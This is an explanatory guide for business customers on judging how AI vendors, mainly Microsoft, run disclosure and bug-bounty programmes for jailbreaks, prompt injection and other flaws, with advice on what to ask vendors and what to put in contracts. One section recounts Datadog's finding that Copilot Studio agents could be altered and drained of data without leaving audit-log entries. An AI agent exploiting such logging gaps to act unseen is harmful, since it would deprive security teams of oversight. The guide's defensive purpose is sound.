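A disclosure programme works if the vendor fixes the flaws people report and tells the affected customers. Outsiders seldom see either step, so they must judge from what the vendor and the finders make public. A published policy is weak evidence, because a vendor can write one and then ignore the reports it receives. Signs that the vendor answers reports are stronger evidence. The best evidence is a specific flaw that someone outside the company has confirmed as fixed and that customers heard about.

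### What outsiders can see

| What the evidence supports | Where to look | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor has a policy | A current security.txt file; a page stating scope, response times and safe harbour | Whether anyone acts on reports |
| The vendor answers reports | Response times on bounty platforms; payment totals; lists of credited researchers; finders' own accounts | Whether the answers lead to fixes |
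| The vendor fixes flaws and tells customers | Advisories; CVE records; retests by finders | Flaws it fixed quietly or has not fixed |

A security.txt file is a short text file at a standard place on a company's website. Under RFC 9116, the internet specification that defined the format in 2022, the file must give a contact for reports and an expiry date. It can also link to the disclosure policy and to a page crediting researchers. A customer can check the file in a minute. An expired file may list an outdated contact, but a current one shows only that someone has renewed it.

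The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that organisations clearly signpost how to report a vulnerability and tell the finder what they have decided to do. The NCSC takes reports about its own website through a form on HackerOne and pays nothing for them, so the lack of a bounty alone is not a reason to mark a vendor down.

Bounty platforms can display a programme's average response time, but this average mixes trivial reports with serious ones, and a quick first response may come from the platform's staff before the vendor has looked at the report. Counts of advisories can also mislead, since a vendor that has published 20 may just be more open than one that has published none.

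Finders' own accounts are often the only way to learn how a vendor treated a report. Finders with a grievance are probably more likely to write these accounts, so the most useful ones give dates and the vendor's replies.

### The UK principles for safeguard bypass programmes

In September 2025 the NCSC and the UK AI Security Institute published advice on disclosure programmes for "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks and similar attacks. The Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* examines how far cybersecurity methods can help with AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies broadly welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had started, and thought such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release and attract more security researchers.

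The agencies' main condition was that a developer must already manage security and disclosure well. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer who doesn't might mishandle the bypasses people report. A bounty brings in more reports but doesn't add staff to fix the flaws. If a vendor has only one engineer who can retrain a classifier, paying 100 finders just lengthens that engineer's queue while more people learn about jailbreaks that still work. The agencies also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work.

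One suggestion is that a programme should have a clear scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its safeguards and deal with the first weaknesses it finds before launching the programme. Otherwise it will pay outsiders to report weaknesses its own staff could have found.

Reports should also be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing conversations. Korman first came across the Copilot audit log flaw by chance but could not provide a screenshot of that happening, apparently because Copilot had cut the old chat short, according to Pistachio. A customer who sees a model misbehave should therefore save the whole conversation immediately.

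The agencies stressed that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They left some hard questions open, including how to judge a bypass without knowing where the model will be used, and how public a programme should be. Their advice draws on the NCSC's research and on the institute's experience of evaluating safeguards and helping to judge a red-teaming contest. The contest is only partial evidence about what makes a permanent programme succeed, because it ended on a set date and a vendor's programme has to keep working for years.

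### Eight questions for a vendor

SecurityBrief UK reports that the NCSC has also advised firms to examine how AI providers respond to newly discovered vulnerabilities. The questions below build on that advice and the UK principles, with some additions for customers.

| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes reported flaws? | A team with the authority to change the model, its classifiers and the app | "We have a bug bounty." |
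| Which flaws are in scope, and where do the others go? | A written list, and a monitored channel for harmful answers and jailbreaks | "Contact customer support." |
| How do you track a report? | A case number, a saved copy of the conversation and a status the finder can see | An automated thank-you email |
| How long do replies and fixes take? | Targets for each severity level, with last year's results | "We act as fast as we can." |
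| Who decides severity? | Staff using published criteria, with an appeal to someone else | "Our decision is final." |
| How do you know a fix works? | We rerun the original prompts and new variants, and repeat this after model updates | "That prompt no longer works." |
| When do you tell customers? | Whenever a flaw may have exposed their data or made their records unreliable | "When they need to install something." |
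| What happens if reports surge? | We have sorting rules, extra staff and a separate route for customers | "That hasn't happened to us." |

A vendor can reasonably refuse to discuss a flaw it has not yet fixed, but it has much less reason to withhold totals, such as how many serious reports it received last year and how many remain open.

### Microsoft's answers

Microsoft publishes enough about its process for an outsider to try to answer all eight questions. The table draws mainly on its *Copilot Bounty Program* and its *Bounty Program Guidelines* (terms last updated on 20 November 2026). The last column lists what a customer can't learn from outside and would have to ask about.

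| Question | What Microsoft has made public | What a customer would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes flaws? | Case managers and engineers reproduce and assess each report | How many of them work on AI flaws |
| Scope | Detailed lists; harmful answers go through the same portal under "AI derived harm" | Which kinds of flaw earn no reward because Microsoft is already working on a broad fix |
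| Tracking | A portal; for Copilot, Microsoft asks for the conversation's ID | Whether a case's status reflects the work being done |
| Speed | Review "typically takes 2 weeks", with no guarantee | How long fixes take at each severity level |
| Severity | Published criteria; one re-review, if the finder asks within 30 days | How often a re-review changes the result |
| Checking fixes | Microsoft has asked at least one finder to retest | Whether it reruns old reports after updates |
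| Telling customers | CVEs for critical cloud flaws | Which less severe flaws it fixed without notice |
| Surges | People who send many unverified reports may face suspension | How long the queue is |

Microsoft does well on policy. It has revised the Copilot bounty's page 16 times since launching the programme in October 2023. In its safe harbour, it treats research within the bounty rules as authorised under US computer-misuse law and waives any conflicting restrictions in its site policies. That should reassure someone testing for prompt injection, but it leaves the usual doubt about whether tests for harmful answers are protected, because they fall outside the bounty.

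The scope of Microsoft's Copilot bounty has gaps that matter to businesses. The bounty covers the consumer product, which researchers must test with a personal account. It does not list Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version companies buy, though a serious flaw in that version could qualify for another bounty or Microsoft's standard award. Microsoft also tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI. A company that has a problem with Copilot usually can't tell whether the model or Microsoft's own software is at fault, so it should report the problem to Microsoft and ask in writing whether Microsoft or OpenAI will deal with it.

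Rewards for AI flaws are lower than those for some conventional flaws. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for a critical prompt injection and up to $30,000 for a critical code injection in the same product. It pays nothing for reports of harmful answers and gives them no severity rating, deciding only whether to investigate. Its category for false information covers content made "with the intent to deceive", which doesn't clearly include a wrong drug dose that a model gives by mistake, though Microsoft says its list of categories is incomplete.

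Microsoft's bounty payments are good evidence that it answers many reports. It paid 562 researchers more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, an average of about $7,900 per report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. But these figures cover all of Microsoft's bounties and leave out rejected reports, so a customer cannot work out how someone reporting a Copilot flaw is likely to fare.

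People who report flaws to Microsoft have little power to speed up a fix. They forfeit the bounty if they set a deadline for the fix at any point in the case, and they must keep their submissions confidential until Microsoft has fixed the flaw. After that, they may describe their work in general terms immediately and publish the full details after 30 days, which is more generous than the terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's jailbreak bounties.

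### A fix that did not last

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of how Microsoft handled one flaw in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents. Datadog found that several administrative changes left no entry in the audit log, contrary to Microsoft's documentation. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, turned off conversation recording and published the altered agent, then returned anonymously to extract its data. The customer's security team would have had no record of the changes.

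| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Datadog reports the flaw |
| 3 September | Microsoft acknowledges the report |
| 15 September | Microsoft confirms that it can reproduce the flaw |
| 23 September | Microsoft rates it Important |
| By 5 October | Microsoft fixes the logging of four types of event |
| 13 November | Datadog reports that two of the four are missing again |
| 16 December | Microsoft says another fix is due on 15 January |
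| 16 January 2026 | Datadog finds that one of the two now appears some of the time |
| 2 March | Microsoft says its engineers cannot reproduce the problem |

Microsoft replied within a day and had a fix within about a month, which is a good result for a flaw below its top severity rating. But when Datadog published its account on 10 March, the two types of event were still not appearing consistently in its tests. Someone who stopped checking in October would have missed this and counted the case as a success. Datadog sells security monitoring and uses the article to promote it, so it gains from showing that Microsoft's logs have gaps. Still, Datadog credits Microsoft's cooperation and gives dates precise enough for Microsoft to dispute.

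The dates also show that a vendor's quoted speed depends on when it starts counting. In *Setting the standard for vulnerability response*, Microsoft set a goal of halving the time from confirming a cloud vulnerability to fixing it. The original fix took at most 20 days by that measure, but up to 33 days from Datadog's report. Counting from confirmation also leaves out reports that engineers cannot reproduce, and many AI flaws appear only some of the time.

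### One click can decide whether customers hear

Microsoft's notices about hosted products have improved. On 4 June 2026 it published *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory on a critical flaw that could have let an outsider obtain information. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and customers did not need to act. It issued the CVE only for transparency, as it had promised in 2024. But Microsoft did not give the dates when the flaw appeared or was fixed, so a customer looking for suspicious activity would not know which weeks to search.

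That promise applies only to critical flaws, so the severity rating matters a lot to customers. Under Microsoft's criteria for AI systems, a prompt injection that steals another user's data is rated Critical if the victim does not have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click something. The same data could leave the company in both cases, but Microsoft has promised a CVE only for the first.

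Customers can't reliably predict the rating from the criteria. Microsoft rated the June flaw Critical, although its CVSS entry lists the attack as needing some action by a user and gives it a score of 6.5 out of 10, which is in the medium range. There may be a good reason for the higher rating, since Microsoft describes its criteria as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. A customer should still ask to be told about flaws rated Important, because Microsoft gave that rating to both the Copilot and the Copilot Studio logging failures.

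### When reports arrive faster than staff can check them

A well-run programme can deteriorate because it receives too many reports. AI tools make it easy to produce a convincing report of a vulnerability that doesn't exist, and someone at the vendor has to check each one. Suppose one report in 20 is genuine and each takes an hour to check. The vendor would spend 20 hours checking reports for every real flaw. If the number of false reports tripled, it would spend 58 hours, and people who report real flaws would wait longer even though the staff were as careful as before.

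GitHub, a site owned by Microsoft where programmers store and share code, has run its own bounty for more than a decade. As the volume of reports grew, it first asked for better ones. In *Raising the bar*, it urged newcomers to include a working demonstration of the flaw and told researchers that one validated finding was worth more than ten speculative ones.

GitHub then took stronger measures, described in its *Next chapter* (2026). From 27 July, it split its bounty into a public programme and a permanent invitation-only one for researchers with a good record. Invited researchers get faster responses, closer contact with GitHub's engineers and more money. A critical flaw earns them $30,000 or more, compared with $10,000 in the public programme. GitHub had previously paid the public $20,000 to $30,000 or more for such a flaw, and it cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level,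 according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

GitHub also began requiring a minimum "signal", HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. People below the threshold can make up to four submissions while they establish a record. A researcher needs one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings to earn an invitation to the better-paid programme.

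These rules are sensible for a company with a long queue, and four attempts should be enough for someone with one real flaw to report. But they make reporting harder for the people most likely to notice problems in everyday use. Korman had never reported a vulnerability to Microsoft before, and found the Copilot audit log flaw while trying to test a feature of Pistachio's own product. Someone in that position has no record on any platform and may not know how to write a professional-looking report. Analysts are more likely to reject valid reports of AI flaws, because they can easily mistake an intermittent failure for a false report.

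Microsoft takes a narrower approach. It allows AI-assisted reports but expects finders to verify them and take responsibility for their accuracy, and it may suspend people who submit many reports that no human has checked. This targets careless reports while still letting newcomers take part, but it relies on staff to recognise which reports are careless.

Growing response times and closing to new finders without offering them another way to report are better warning signs than lower rewards or an entry threshold, which don't prove that a programme is failing. Rechecking the rules every few months is worthwhile because the programme may have changed since the customer signed the contract.

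### Sending a report and asking for figures

A customer can test a programme most directly by reporting a real flaw. Anyone who uses a hosted model heavily will soon find a suitable one, such as a missing log entry or a setting that does not work as documented. The flaw should be harmless enough that a slow response does no damage. Inventing a flaw would waste the vendor's time and could get the customer banned.

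The customer should record when it receives the automatic receipt, the first reply from a person, the decision and the fix. It should also note what the replies say, because an analyst who asks which model version was in use, or how often the failure occurs, has evidently read the report. After the fix, the customer should repeat the test several times, then again a month or two later. If a fault used to appear in 30% of attempts and had not been fixed, ten attempts in a row would show no fault only about 3% of the time.

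One report is a very small sample. A vendor that prioritises reports well will handle a harmless flaw slowly, so a long wait may reflect good judgement. A large customer may also get a faster response than an unknown researcher would. The test is therefore better at showing whether the vendor neglects reports than how it would handle an emergency.

For serious flaws, the customer needs the vendor's own figures. Useful figures would include the typical and slowest times to fix at each severity level, counted from the day the report arrived. They would also include the number and age of reports still open, and how many flaws came back after a fix. An average time to fix is not enough, because it counts only the flaws the vendor has fixed. If a vendor fixes nine flaws in ten days each and leaves another open for 300 days, its average is still ten days.

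Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent body that would publish the frequency and severity of jailbreaks for each model, and the time taken to fix them. Until such a body exists, a customer has no easy way to verify a vendor's figures, but can compare them with dated accounts from finders and ask the vendor to explain any large difference.

### What to put in the contract

A customer can rely more on a contract than on a public policy. Microsoft, for example, can change or cancel its bounty programme at any time and for any reason, but it can't change a negotiated agreement on its own unless the agreement allows that.

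Buyers in Britain and elsewhere can start with the UK government's *Software Security Code of Practice* (2025), which sets out 14 principles for vendors that supply software to businesses. The government notes that poor communication between suppliers and customers can make an incident worse. Suppliers that join the government's *Software Security Ambassadors Scheme* publicly commit to publishing, within a year, either a self-assessment against the code or verification by a third party. Buyers can ask for that document, and should give more weight to third-party verification than to a self-assessment. The code covers software in general, so buyers will need to add terms on AI.

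The most valuable contract term is one that requires the vendor to notify the customer of flaws. It could set a deadline of five working days after the vendor confirms any flaw that may have exposed the customer's data or made its logs incomplete, whatever severity rating the vendor gave it. The notice should include the dates affected and what the customer ought to check. Vendors will reasonably want to withhold technical details until they have a fix. If a vendor can't tell which customers a flaw affected, it should notify everyone who could have been affected. However, a customer may never find out that the vendor broke this term, because an unannounced fix on the server leaves little trace.

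Named contacts let a customer report problems without going through the public queue. The contract should list a security role and a deputy, because individuals change jobs. It should also include an out-of-hours number for emergencies. An account manager is a poor substitute unless that person can reach the engineers. When the customer buys through a reseller, both companies should name a contact and agree which of them takes charge of a report. Even a good contact can't guarantee that the engineers will prioritise the problem.

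Permission to test should specify which accounts, dates and kinds of request it covers, including requests the usage policy would otherwise forbid. It should also protect the customer from automatic suspension. Testing from a separate account is still wise, so that a mistaken ban doesn't cut off the customer's staff. A vendor can reasonably refuse tests involving weapons, and its permission cannot cover other companies' systems that an agent might reach.

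Large companies and governments can negotiate all of this, but a ten-person clinic will almost certainly have to accept the standard terms. It can still compare vendors' terms before buying, subscribe to the vendor's security advisories and keep its own logs of what its agents do. A trade association or a reseller with thousands of small clients may get further by putting the same eight questions to a vendor and sharing the answers, because the vendor would have more to lose by ignoring them.
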